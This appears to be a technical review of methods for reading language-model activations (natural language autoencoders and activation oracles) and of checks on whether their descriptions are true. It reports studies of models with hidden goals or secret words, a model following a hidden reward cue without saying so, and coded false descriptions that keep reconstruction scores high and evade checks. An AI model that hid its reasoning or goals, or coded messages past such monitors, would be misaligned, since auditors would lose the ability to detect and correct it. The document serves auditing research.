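A verbalizer and a reconstructor train together, so they could develop a code in which words mean something different to the reconstructor than to a human reader. Reconstruction could then be excellent even if the ordinary meaning of the text were irrelevant. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by measuring how much the FVE fell when they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled the bullet points or translated the text into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. Removing contradictory claims or condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those changes also remove information.

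Dingeto found a similar pattern in the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. Paraphrasing the description kept 89% of the reconstruction score, replacing words with synonyms kept 83%, and masking the content words kept 4%. So the reconstructor responds to what the words mean, which is good evidence against a code based on unusual spelling, punctuation or sentence order.

These tests can miss a code made of false statements. If the verbalizer writes "market" whenever the text is about a forest, a paraphrase or a French translation still mentions a market, and the reconstructor can still use it. Dingeto found such codes in all five ordinary training runs on the artificial stories and marketplace scenes. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The description scored 0.94, but only one of its five details was true.

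| Detail in the description | True? | Fall in score when reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Name: Mia | yes | 0.01 |
| Place: market | no | 0.10 |
| Object: mirror | no | 0.11 |
| Activity: painting | no | 0.14 |
| Thing found: shell | no | 0.00 |

With a cutoff of 0.05, the reversal check passes three false claims and flags the only true one. The activity comes after the point in the story where Dingeto took the activation, so the activation could not have contained it. The reconstructor apparently used the word "paint" as a signal for something else.

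To reveal the code, Dingeto scored the same descriptions with a second reconstructor that had never seen this verbalizer's output. The first reconstruction depended on 53–89% of the claims containing coded details, and the second on only 8–23%. True claims kept their effect, so the second reconstructor was not simply worse. A large gap between two reconstructors could therefore serve as a warning by itself, though this requires training another model.

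It's unclear how common such codes are in full-sized NLAs. Dingeto found signs of them with Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. The reconstruction depended on 48% of the words that the verbalizer described as being in the text, but only 6% of those words were actually there. But that verbalizer had learned to fill in a fixed template, and a code may form more easily in a template than in free prose.

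### Identifying an activation and explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that the check is even less informative about a model's reasoning than about the source text. They imagine a description that says an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about the words identifies the activation, and the reconstructor may not need the part about the decision, which explains what the activation does. Replacing that decision with a false one, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the reconstruction error only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction.

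Šekrst and Geld also suggest another interpretation of the deletion test. They argue that if reconstruction measured truth, all false claims would matter equally, whether or not they were related to the text. Related false claims matter more, which suggests that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's subject, and that true claims matter most because they are usually the closest. This is plausible, but the test can't settle it, because a related false claim is often partly true. If a claim names the wrong Joseon chronicle, for example, it still correctly implies that the passage is about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted only claims about the source text, so the test doesn't show what happens when claims about the model's reasoning are deleted.

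Their best evidence that descriptions capture something about the model comes from steering. In one experiment, the system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The experimenters changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's descriptions at one token of the prompt. They turned the original and edited descriptions into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a change in a random direction. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it didn't work simply by making the model more likely to repeat a word. The setting was fragile, though, because small changes to the prompt affected which numbers the model chose.

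Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiment links the activation to the choice, but they point out that the added vector may have acted like a new instruction in the prompt, so the result doesn't establish that the original state was a belief about rewards. They still propose the same method as a check on individual explanations. A user would edit the explanatory claim and reconstruct an activation from each version of the explanation. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the claim remains unverified. If it does, the user can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behavior changes as the claim predicts.

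Steering is a much better test than reconstruction error because it checks the claim against the model's behavior, but it is slower. The rhyme edit worked only about half the time, and fully replacing Opus 4.6's activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change its rhyme at all. A failed edit doesn't prove that the claim was false, because the relevant plan may have been at another layer or spread over several tokens.

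Researchers disagree less about how to use NLAs than the argument over reconstruction suggests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions became more informative on their evaluations as FVE rose, but they don't treat low reconstruction error as proof that a description is true. They advise readers to look for themes and for claims repeated across tokens, and to confirm important findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that the claims that matter most, such as whether a model has a hidden goal, are the hardest to confirm, because a production model has no known answer to check them against.

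### Rewarding more than the average

If reconstruction ignores useful information, changing the reconstruction task may give the verbalizer a better reward. Lek and colleagues' version, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. The noisy copy is

$$x_t = a_t h + b_t \epsilon, \qquad a_t^2 + b_t^2 = 1$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ set the mix. The reconstructor has to work out what noise was added, and the verbalizer gets a higher reward when its description helps. The reward combines many noise levels, because a nearly clean copy reveals the activation without any description, and a copy that is almost all noise leaves only the average to predict.

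In the example with four directions, suppose the true activation is (1, 0), which points right. After allowing for the mix, the noisy copy is at (0.55, 0.5), and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6. Without a description, the probability is about 51% for right and 44% for up, so the best estimate lies between them, at about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal", which earned no credit under the ordinary error, rules out up and down, so the best estimate moves to about (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.01.

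Flow-NLA had a lower assertion risk on all three target models, and its descriptions were almost as useful for picking the true continuation of a text.

| Target model | Assertion risk, ordinary NLA | Assertion risk, Flow-NLA | Continuation picked, ordinary NLA | Continuation picked, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
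| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 96.0% | 95.4% |

This is an improvement, but most claims still lack support. The new reward still favors any text that helps predict the activation, even if its wording is unsupported. Lek and colleagues also caution that they can't attribute the whole improvement to the new reward because of some differences in how they ran the models.

They use the denoising score for training and don't test it as a warning of confabulation. The score is part of a lower bound on how probable the activation is given the description, and the bound has another term that varies from one activation to the next. Scores are therefore comparable between two descriptions of the same activation, but a single cutoff for all activations would be hard to justify.

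### Training the target model to be easier to read

Dingeto's solution leaves the NLA's reward alone and changes the target model. The method, called RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to one of the target model's layers during training. Each predictor has to read some chosen content from the activation, such as whether a particular word occurred recently. The target model learns to minimize

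$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{predictors}}$$

where the first term is its ordinary prediction loss and $w$ sets the weight of the second. This encourages the model to keep the chosen content in a form that a simple probe can find. An auditor can then train a new probe and compare its reading with each claim in a description.

In one test on the artificial stories with an ordinary target model, such a probe was confident enough to flag only 27 of 733 false claims about content that the model had already read, although all 27 flags were correct. After RECAP training, a new NLA made no false claims of that kind, and the hidden codes didn't appear in any run. The target model's prediction loss barely changed.

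The results on Pythia-160M were more mixed. Dingeto trained the model to keep 64 common words readable. Of the words that a new verbalizer listed as present, 44% were, compared with 6% for a model without the extra training. The verbalizer was still wrong more often than right, but the probe was very good at distinguishing its true claims from its false ones, with an AUROC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 for a probe on the ordinary model.

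The probe on the RECAP model also withstood an attack that nearly defeated the reconstruction score. Dingeto replaced true words in descriptions with false ones, choosing each false word to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. A random false word lowered the score by 0.173, but the best choice lowered it by only 0.022. The RECAP probe still had an AUROC of 0.952, while the probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.508. A probe reads the activation directly, so editing the description doesn't change its output, but it can detect a false word only if the relevant content is readable from the activation.

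The protection covers only the chosen content. For the next 64 words on the frequency list, the RECAP model's probe did no better than the ordinary model's (0.66 against 0.70). Most of the advantage also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors, so a developer would have to keep using them during fine-tuning. An auditor who receives a finished model would have to retrain it to use the method. The predictors also need known answers to learn from, which are easy to get for words in a text but not for a model's intentions.

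## Reading confidence from the decoder's own answers

An oracle's one-word answer contains too little information to rebuild an activation, so a user can't check it by reconstruction. But because an oracle is a language model, it assigns a probability to every token it writes and can answer the same question many times. A user can build a warning score from either the probabilities or the repeated answers, without a reconstructor or a reference set.

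### Five scores on one task

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp compared five such scores on the secret-word task. This task needs no judge because an answer is correct if it names the hidden word. They tested four oracles, one each for Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, with 20 hidden words and 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. Without the activations, an oracle's input would be identical for all 20 words, so it could not be right more than 5% of the time.

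The simplest score is the probability that the oracle gave to its answer word. If the word consists of the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the score is the product of their probabilities:

$$c_{\text{word}} = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(x_t \mid \text{everything before } x_t)$$

A word made of two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5 gets a score of 0.4. Computing the score requires one answer and access to the oracle's token probabilities. The score tends to be too low because it covers only one of the ways the oracle could have written the same answer.

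Agreement gets around this. The user asks the same question $k = 20$ times with some randomness in the sampling, reduces each reply to an answer word $a_i$, and takes the most common one, $a^*$. The confidence is its share of the replies:

$$c_{\text{agree}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a^*]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two words match and 0 otherwise. Agreement works even if the user can see only the oracle's text, but it requires 20 answers instead of one.

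The user can also ask the oracle directly. After it has answered, it gets the question "On a scale of 0 to 100, how confident are you?" and writes a number $n$. The score is

$$c_{\text{written}} = \frac{n}{100}$$

Fixed labels put the same question but restrict the reply to "very low", "low", "medium", "high" or "very high". The software computes the log probability $s_j$ of each label and rescales the five so that they sum to 1:

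$$q_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{5} e^{s_i}}$$

The version in the table below uses the probability of "very high" as the confidence. Like the first score, it requires token probabilities.

Candidate scoring applies the same arithmetic to the answers themselves. The user supplies a list of possible answers, and the software computes the log probability $s(w)$ of each word $w$ on the list. The word with the highest score becomes the answer, with the confidence

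$$c_{\text{cand}} = \max_{w} \frac{e^{s(w)}}{\sum_{w'} e^{s(w')}}$$

In principle, only this method requires a list, but in the experiment the software also searched for the 20 secret words to extract answers from free text. An auditor without the list would need another extraction rule and might get slightly worse results from the other methods.

### Results on four oracles

The table gives the lowest and highest values across the four oracles.

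| Score | What the user needs | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate scoring | list of answers, token probabilities | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Agreement, temperature 1 | 20 sampled answers | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the answer word | token probabilities | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Label "very high" | token probabilities | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
| Written number | one extra question | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

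Candidate scoring had the highest AUROC on every oracle, the labels came fourth, and the written number had the lowest. Agreement and the probability of the answer word each came second on two oracles and third on the other two. On every oracle, at least 90% of the more confident half of the candidate-scoring answers were correct.

When no labelled examples are available, agreement at temperature 1 is the safest choice for free text, because its worst calibration error (0.18) is the lowest of the free-text methods. The label score was the best-calibrated method on both 27-billion-parameter models, but its error on Qwen3-8B was 0.43. Without labelled examples, a user could not know whether the label score was well calibrated for their model.

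These AUROCs pool all 20 words, so a confidence score could get a high AUROC just by separating easy words from hard ones. A smaller run suggests that this explains only a little of the result. When Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp kept only "snow" and "ship", which the Qwen3-8B oracle finds 73% and 58% of the time, agreement had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for all 20 words.

### Why a list of candidates raises accuracy

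Candidate scoring also gave more correct answers. Accuracy rose from 23% to 53% on Qwen3.6-27B (as mentioned earlier), from 41% to 65% on Qwen3-8B, from 22% to 59% on Gemma-2-9B and from 43% to 55% on Gemma-3-27B.

The oracles' wrong answers in free text explain the gain. Depending on the oracle, 98% to 100% of them named none of the 20 words. The oracle instead wrote "secret", "password" or "yes", often copying a word from its question, or wrote nothing. These generic replies take probability away from the hidden word, an effect known as surface form competition. The numbers below are invented.

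| Reply | Probability in free text | After rescaling over the list |
|---|---|---|
| secret | 0.40 | not on the list |
| password | 0.20 | not on the list |
| moon | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| snow | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| the 18 other listed words | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| anything else | 0.20 | not on the list |

In free text this oracle writes "secret", although it ranks "moon" first among the real candidates. On the samples where the actual oracles named none of the listed words, candidate scoring found the hidden word 32% to 48% of the time. Even when none of 20 sampled answers contained the hidden word, scoring found it in 23% to 30% of cases, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. So a wrong answer in free text doesn't show that the oracle failed to read the word from the activation.

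The rescaled confidence can mislead when the list omits the right word. If the user had left out "moon", "snow" would be the top answer with a confidence of 0.05/0.08, or about 0.63, which is higher than the correct answer's 0.60. Every list in the experiment contained the right word, but an auditor who suspects a hidden objective may not be able to write such a list. A high confidence could then mean only that the other candidates were worse. Checking the listed words' total probability before rescaling would help (it is 0.20 with "moon" on the list and 0.08 without it).

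### Tuning the temperature on five words

Agreement estimates how likely the oracle is to repeat its answer, so it is a good measure of confidence only if it roughly matches how often the oracle is right. The match depends on the sampling temperature $T$, which controls how random the answers are. Each token is sampled with probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its probability at $T = 1$. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33. A low temperature therefore raises agreement whether or not the answer is right. On Gemma-2-9B, where the oracle is right only 22% of the time, agreement had a calibration error of 0.61 at temperature 0.3 and 0.04 at 1.75.

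The best temperature ranged from 1.0 on Qwen3-8B to 2.0 on Qwen3.6-27B, and a user can't work it out from the accuracy alone. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp choose it with a few words whose answers they know:

1. Sample answers for the labelled words at several temperatures.
2. Compute the average agreement and the accuracy at each temperature.
3. Pick the temperature at which the two are closest.

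If average agreement on the labelled words is 0.48 at temperature 0.7, 0.36 at temperature 1 and 0.26 at temperature 1.5, while accuracy stays near 0.25, the rule gives a temperature of 1.5.

Five words are enough because the rule sets a single number from two averages and doesn't have to estimate how accuracy varies with confidence. With one word the averages are less reliable, since accuracy can differ tenfold between words. On Gemma-3-27B, the calibration error on the remaining words was 0.135 at the default temperature, 0.127 after tuning on one word, 0.124 after five and 0.122 after ten. The best temperature in hindsight gave 0.117. Tuning therefore helped only slightly on Gemma-3-27B, and it couldn't help on Qwen3-8B, where the default was already the best setting. Gemma-2-9B had much more room for improvement, with an error of 0.18 at the default.

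Getting five labelled words also takes more work than it may seem. Each word needs its own fine-tuned target model with a known secret, and each word contributes 300 samples. So the user needs five such models, and 20 answers for each of the 1,500 samples at every temperature tried.

Fewer answers can be used, but the calibration error rises. On Qwen3-8B, it was 0.06 with 20 answers, 0.07 with 10, 0.13 with 5 and 0.24 with 3. Small samples overstate confidence partly because the most common of $k$ answers always has a share of at least $1/k$, so even three different answers give an agreement of 0.33.

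With more labelled data, a user can instead rescale the probability of the answer word to match the observed accuracy. This worked about as well as agreement among 20 answers and needed only one answer. But rescaling can make even a useless score look calibrated. It cut the calibration error of the oracle's written confidence from 0.58 to below 0.01 when fitted on half of the Qwen3-8B samples and tested on the other half. Since the written confidence hardly separates right from wrong answers (AUROC 0.52), the rescaled score must give nearly every answer a confidence close to the oracle's overall accuracy.

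### Keeping only answers that agree

Bauer and colleagues use agreement as a filter rather than as a probability. Requiring agreement of at least 0.8 raised precision on the secret-word task from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the items. Lowering the threshold keeps more items but lets in more errors.

This is a large improvement for a method that needs no training, list or token probabilities, and they recommend it for anyone using an oracle to find specific facts. But the filter discards many correct answers, so it is better suited to an auditor who wants a few reliable leads than to one who needs an answer for every case.

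### Why the written number fails

The oracles almost always wrote a high confidence number, and on Gemma-2-9B they wrote "100" for essentially every sample. For the Qwen3.6-27B copy that hides "blue", Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp show one correct and one incorrect answer, both with a stated confidence of 100%. Agreement was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. Across all the Qwen3.6-27B samples, stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones, with an AUROC of 0.40.

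The fixed labels suggest that the oracle's outputs contain some information about its reliability. The most likely label was "very high" on nearly every sample, so the label by itself is as uninformative as the number. But the probability of that label tended to be higher when the answer was right. Chat models learn to sound confident, and a score based on all five probabilities can pick up differences that the written reply doesn't show.

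Research on ordinary language models has found something similar. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained two linear probes on a model's activations, one to predict how often the model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts and the other to predict the confidence it states in its written answer. Both probes worked, but in Qwen2.5-7B their directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. When the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same reply, the directions for high accuracy and high confidence were largely opposite, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

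That could help explain the Qwen3.6-27B oracle's higher numbers after wrong answers. However, Miao and Ungar studied models answering questions about mathematics and general knowledge, whereas an oracle answers questions about another model's activations, so its errors may have different causes.

### Three scores built on the inserted activation

In an appendix, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp report three more scores that make use of how an activation is added to an oracle's hidden state. None did as well overall as agreement at a tuned temperature.

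One confidence score is the share of answers that agree across the runs at five insertion strengths described earlier. If the oracle reads the activation clearly, a small change in strength shouldn't alter the word. The AUROC was 0.76 on Qwen3-8B, 0.73 on Qwen3.6-27B and 0.68 on Gemma-3-27B, but 0.50 on Gemma-2-9B. Five answers allow only five confidence values, and the calibration error was between 0.40 and 0.65. The researchers still consider the method useful as a yes/no check of whether an answer is stable.

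The other two use power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a power of 2 sharpens them to 0.69 and 0.31, and a power of 8 to 0.96 and 0.04. The sampler starts from one answer, repeatedly proposes a new ending, and accepts or rejects each proposal according to the sharpened probabilities.

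The share of accepted proposals barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.60. It might have shown when the oracle's probability was split between answers, but the oracle puts almost all its probability on one answer, right or wrong, so the sampler accepts nearly every proposal.

Agreement between ten independent samplers did better. At a power of 2, its AUROC on Qwen3.6-27B was 0.86, about the same as ordinary agreement, but it took five times as long and had a higher calibration error on every oracle. At a power of 8, all ten samplers ended on the same answer, so their agreement was always 1.

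### Yes/no questions with a biased oracle

On yes/no questions, the oracle's written answer can leave out most of the information it has extracted from the activations. In the sycophancy test by Bauer and colleagues, one oracle defaulted to "No" and its written answers had an accuracy of 0.50, but the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83.

Write the gap as

$$m = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

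The oracle writes "Yes" when the gap $m$ is above 0. In an invented example, three sycophantic responses have gaps of −0.5, −1.0 and −2.0, and three non-sycophantic ones have gaps of −1.5, −2.5 and −3.0. All six gaps are negative, so the oracle always answers "No" and its accuracy is 50%. But the sycophantic response has the higher gap in eight of the nine possible pairings of a sycophantic response with a non-sycophantic one, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. Moving the cutoff from 0 to −2.25 would make five of the six answers correct. The user needs labelled examples to find that cutoff, because it can't be calculated from the AUROC.

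This oracle's "No" is right exactly when the response isn't sycophantic, so the same 0.89 also measures how well its probability of "No" separates right answers from wrong ones. That probability can therefore be a useful confidence score even when the written answer never changes. Estimating it from sampled answers would work less well. The oracle answers "No" about 95% of the time at a gap of −3.0 and about 88% of the time at −2.0, and these rates are hard to tell apart with 20 samples.

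*Telling FIBS* (2026) uses an oracle's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" to check whether a model with a hidden goal is lying about having responded truthfully. The score is P(No) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), where a higher value means less truthful. "Yes" and "No" together always had at least 99.7% of the probability, so ignoring other replies loses almost no information.

The order of the options can also bias the gap, so it helps to average over both orders of "evaluation" and "deployment", as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* does. If the activation contributes $s$ to the gap, and the order adds $b$ in one case and subtracts $b$ in the other, the average of $s + b$ and $s - b$ is $s$. Averaging would not cancel a preference for the word "deployment" that is the same in both positions.

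### Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens

A user can't ask an NLA to choose between answers, but can run it on several neighbouring activations and see which claims recur. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, extracted the claims it made at the final token, and counted how often each one also appeared at the nine earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. As in their other results on false claims, a language model judged whether the claims were true, and the test covered only claims about the input text.

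The researchers apply the same rule to claims about the model itself, and in one case other evidence supported it. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In five such transcripts, the NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply long before the model switched to it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This led them to suspect bad training data, and they later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

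Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how often true and false specifics recur. They applied four released NLAs to models that each hide a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") and described every token of the transcripts. The descriptions named the model's own secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. At positions where the text was the same for all three words, they named the model's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time.

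Requiring a word to recur in only a few descriptions works better than requiring a majority, which would reject even the correct word. Suppose a user reads descriptions of ten positions, and each description has a 20% chance of containing a given true word and a 2.8% chance of containing a given false one. If the positions were independent, the true word would appear at least twice 62% of the time and the false one 3% of the time. But neighbouring activations are similar, so the ten descriptions provide less evidence than ten independent ones would.

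How often a true claim recurs also depends on what it is about. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, descriptions mentioned a secret word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else. But when the target model made up a result because a tool was broken, descriptions from any part of the made-up passage were about equally likely to reveal the fabrication, using phrases such as "mock license records". A reader who trusts only repeated claims would therefore miss many true ones like those about the secret word.

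A theme can be informative even if it appears in the descriptions at only one token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model noticed the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive.

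### Habits, paraphrases and one-word secrets

A decoder that makes the same mistake every time will still give answers that agree with each other. An oracle that gives the same number for every arithmetic problem, or answers "No" to every question, would get an agreement score close to 1. Repetition across tokens has the same weakness, since the NLA that learned to add "Carthage must be destroyed" to every description would have passed any repetition test.

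In the secret-word experiment, many wrong answers came from a habit of copying a word from the question or the chat message, but agreement was usually lower for these answers than for correct ones.

Agreement between free summaries is also harder to count. Two secret words either match or they don't, but "the bakery won a national prize" and "an award-winning bakery" make nearly the same claim in different words. A user would have to split each summary into claims and have a language model match them by meaning. The earlier results on judges showed that such a model may miss a change in a single detail, in which case it would count a false variant as agreement. Vague claims would also score well, because "a passage about a business" is compatible with almost any summary of the bakery text.

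The probability score also works poorly for long answers. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 12%, so a long sentence would score low even if the oracle gave every token a high probability. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp avoid this by using only the tokens of the answer word, but an answer to "Why did the assistant refuse?" has no single answer word.

Bauer and colleagues suggest collecting topics that appear in many descriptions of the same activation and using them as training questions for oracles. They did not test whether such topics are true often enough for that purpose.

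The errors in the secret-word task also differ from the confabulations that worry auditors. In free text, the oracles rarely named a wrong secret. When the Qwen3-8B oracle named a word on the list, the word was correct about 97% of the time. The AUROCs for agreement and answer-word probability therefore mostly show that these scores can separate the hidden word from filler such as "password". A confabulated king or year may be as fluent and probable as the true one.

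Candidate scoring provides more relevant evidence because it always returns a listed word, so every error is a specific wrong answer. Its AUROC was still above 0.9, but the test used 20 common words and a list that always included the right one, which made the task easier. All four oracles also came from the same training recipe. Nobody has yet shown that any of these scores separates true answers from false ones on open questions about a model's reasons or intentions.

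## Testing whether the description depends on the activation

An oracle that gives the same number for every arithmetic problem will look confident and consistent no matter how many times a user samples it. To detect this failure, the user has to change the activation the oracle receives and check whether the answer changes.

A decoder may answer from its own knowledge and the hints in the question without using the activation, or it may use the activation only for text inversion. Changing the activation changes the answer only in the second case, so the two problems need different controls.

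### Four controls

| Control | What the user does | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| No activation | asks the oracle the same question with nothing inserted | the answer stays the same |
| Swapped activation | inserts an activation from another input | the answer stays the same although it should differ |
| Text only | gives an ordinary language model the nearby words and the question | the model gives the same answer |
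| Matched tokens | changes the earlier context but keeps the tokens at the chosen positions | the answer stays the same, or changes only to repeat words just before those tokens |

The simplest control is to leave out the activation, but an oracle's training examples all contain activations, so it may produce odd output without one. A changed answer is therefore weak evidence that the oracle used the activation, while an unchanged answer is a much clearer warning that it didn't. Swapping in an activation from another input avoids this problem because the oracle still receives an ordinary activation. The other input should have a different correct answer, because if both transcripts contain a formal assistant, "Formal and professional" should stay the same.

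With access to token probabilities, a user can turn the swap into a warning score. Let $a$ be the oracle's answer to the question $q$, $h$ the real activation and $h_1, \dots, h_m$ activations from other inputs:

$$D(a) = \log P(a \mid q, h) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(a \mid q, h_j)$$

Suppose the oracle answers "10" with a probability of 0.30, and that answer has probabilities of 0.31, 0.28 and 0.29 when the oracle is given three other activations. Then $D$ is about 0.02. If the oracle answers "moon" with a probability of 0.12, and that answer has probabilities of 0.002, 0.003 and 0.001 with the other activations, $D$ is about 4.2. Scoring answers by their probability alone would rank "10" higher, even though only "moon" depends on the activation. None of the studies below tests $D$ on individual answers, so its AUROC is unknown.

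Lek and colleagues make a related comparison for NLA descriptions. A judge answers a question about a text with the matching description, with no description, and with the description of a similar text that has a different answer. If $L$ is the negative log probability that the judge gives to the correct answer, they compute

$$\text{gain} = L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{matched}}, \qquad \text{penalty} = L_{\text{other}} - L_{\text{none}}$$

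If the probability is 0.75 with the matching description, 0.5 with no description and 0.3 with the wrong description, the gain is ln(0.75/0.5) = 0.41 and the penalty is ln(0.5/0.3) = 0.51. The two are reported separately because a large total could come mostly from the wrong description being misleading. A gain near zero suggests that the matching description lacks the detail needed to tell the two texts apart.

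Swapping descriptions between unrelated texts is too easy a test for this kind of decoder. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites a result from Chalnev, whose decoder's descriptions could be matched to the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Linear probes still classified the same activations better than the decoder did, and Chalnev took the high score mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

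*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a more demanding control. The experimenters combined the activations of three words from an analogy, such as "king", "man" and "woman", and checked whether the NLA's description of the result named the fourth word, "queen". Because the third word alone might suggest the answer, they also had the NLA describe that word's activation by itself. They counted only the analogies where this second description never mentioned the answer. The NLAs still recovered the answer from the combined activation, but at later positions in the prompt, the smaller models' successes depended partly on the third word.

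An activation swap is easier to interpret when the possible answers stay fixed. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) changes the activation given to a method that ranks candidate concepts, while keeping the list of candidates the same.

### Vague answers and repeated numbers

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* contains the most detailed use of these controls on activation oracles. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran most of their tests on the released oracle for Qwen3-32B, with activations from halfway through the model, a depth they chose after comparing layers.

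They first asked 77 questions about 33 reasoning transcripts on subjects such as geometry, physics and logic. A Claude Opus judge classified 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. For example, when the target model worked through a puzzle about liars and truth-tellers, the oracle's answer described uncertainty about "whether the logical deductions are consistent with the given conditions". That answer would fit nearly any logic puzzle, so it could stay the same and still be true if the activations were swapped for those from another puzzle.

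The answer "the number 10", mentioned earlier, comes from a test in which the target model solved arithmetic problems without writing out its reasoning and the oracle had to predict the results. The oracle gave that answer for all four problems that Jakkli and colleagues show. When asked a different question, it answered "value of 12" for two of the problems and "value of 123456789" for a third. They report the same repetition whether the oracle received the whole prompt or only the tokens that open the assistant's turn.

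This works as a swap test, and the oracle failed it. The researchers caution that the right number may have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, which they did not check rigorously. This is plausible because oracles on the secret-word task often ranked the right word first among the candidates but wrote something else. The failure shows that the written answer didn't depend on the problem, but it leaves open whether the oracle had picked up anything about the number.

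### Same tokens, different state

The matched-token test used 25 pairs of problems. Each pair had a complete version and one that left out information the model needed, such as the length (25 m) and width (10 m) of a swimming pool. Jakkli and colleagues collected 54 phrases from the target model's reasoning that didn't indicate whether the problem was complete, such as "No, because it's a". They then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information.

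| Problem | Tokens the oracle read | Oracle reported missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | written by the model | 59% |
| Incomplete | written by the model | 78% |
| Incomplete | copied from the complete version | 57% |

The oracle reported missing information 19 points more often when something was missing, but this difference disappeared when the tokens were held fixed (last row). Without that row, the oracle would seem to have some ability to detect missing information. With the tokens fixed, it gave the same classification for 53 of the 54 phrases, and it never correctly identified what was missing. Even for complete problems, it reported missing information more than half the time.

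Jakkli and colleagues conclude that the oracle may rely largely on surface cues in this setup. Another explanation is that the activations hardly differed between the two versions. Forcing the model to continue with text from the complete version could have changed its state, and a phrase like "No, because it's a" may carry little information about the problem anyway. A probe trained on the same activations would help decide between these explanations. If it could distinguish the two versions, that would show that the activations did differ and the oracle missed the difference.

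Jakkli and colleagues did train a probe for another test, on sycophancy. Adding a hint about the user's preference reliably changed the model's answer, but the model never mentioned the hint in its written reasoning. Given the whole response, the oracle separated 10 responses with a hint from 10 without one with an AUROC of 0.60. The probe reached 0.77, but this is probably too high because they tested it on its own training examples. With only 10 responses of each kind, the AUROC of random guessing would have a standard error of about 0.13, so the oracle's 0.60 is compatible with either no ability or moderately good ability.

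### Backtracking and nearby keywords

Reasoning models often stop and reconsider a step, usually with a word like "Wait". Jakkli and colleagues generated 2,000 reasoning transcripts on arithmetic problems and found 2,300 places where the model reconsidered and the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. They asked the oracle what the model was uncertain about, what information it lacked and which alternatives it was considering.

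About 10% of the answers (230) were correct and specific. After removing every case that a language model could answer from the preceding text alone, about 100 remained, reported as 5%. These are the best evidence that the oracle sometimes gets information from the activation beyond what the text provides. But they are of little use to an auditor, because there are few of them and the auditor would not know which ones they were.

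The result of a text-only control depends on how much text the language model gets. In a separate comparison, a language model answered 0 of 181 questions correctly when it saw only the tokens at the chosen positions, and 51 when it also saw the user's prompt. The tokens-only control is too easy to beat, because the activations at those tokens also carry information about earlier ones. But giving the language model the whole transcript can make an oracle look redundant even when it did read the answer from the activation. That control is still the relevant one for an auditor who already has the transcript.

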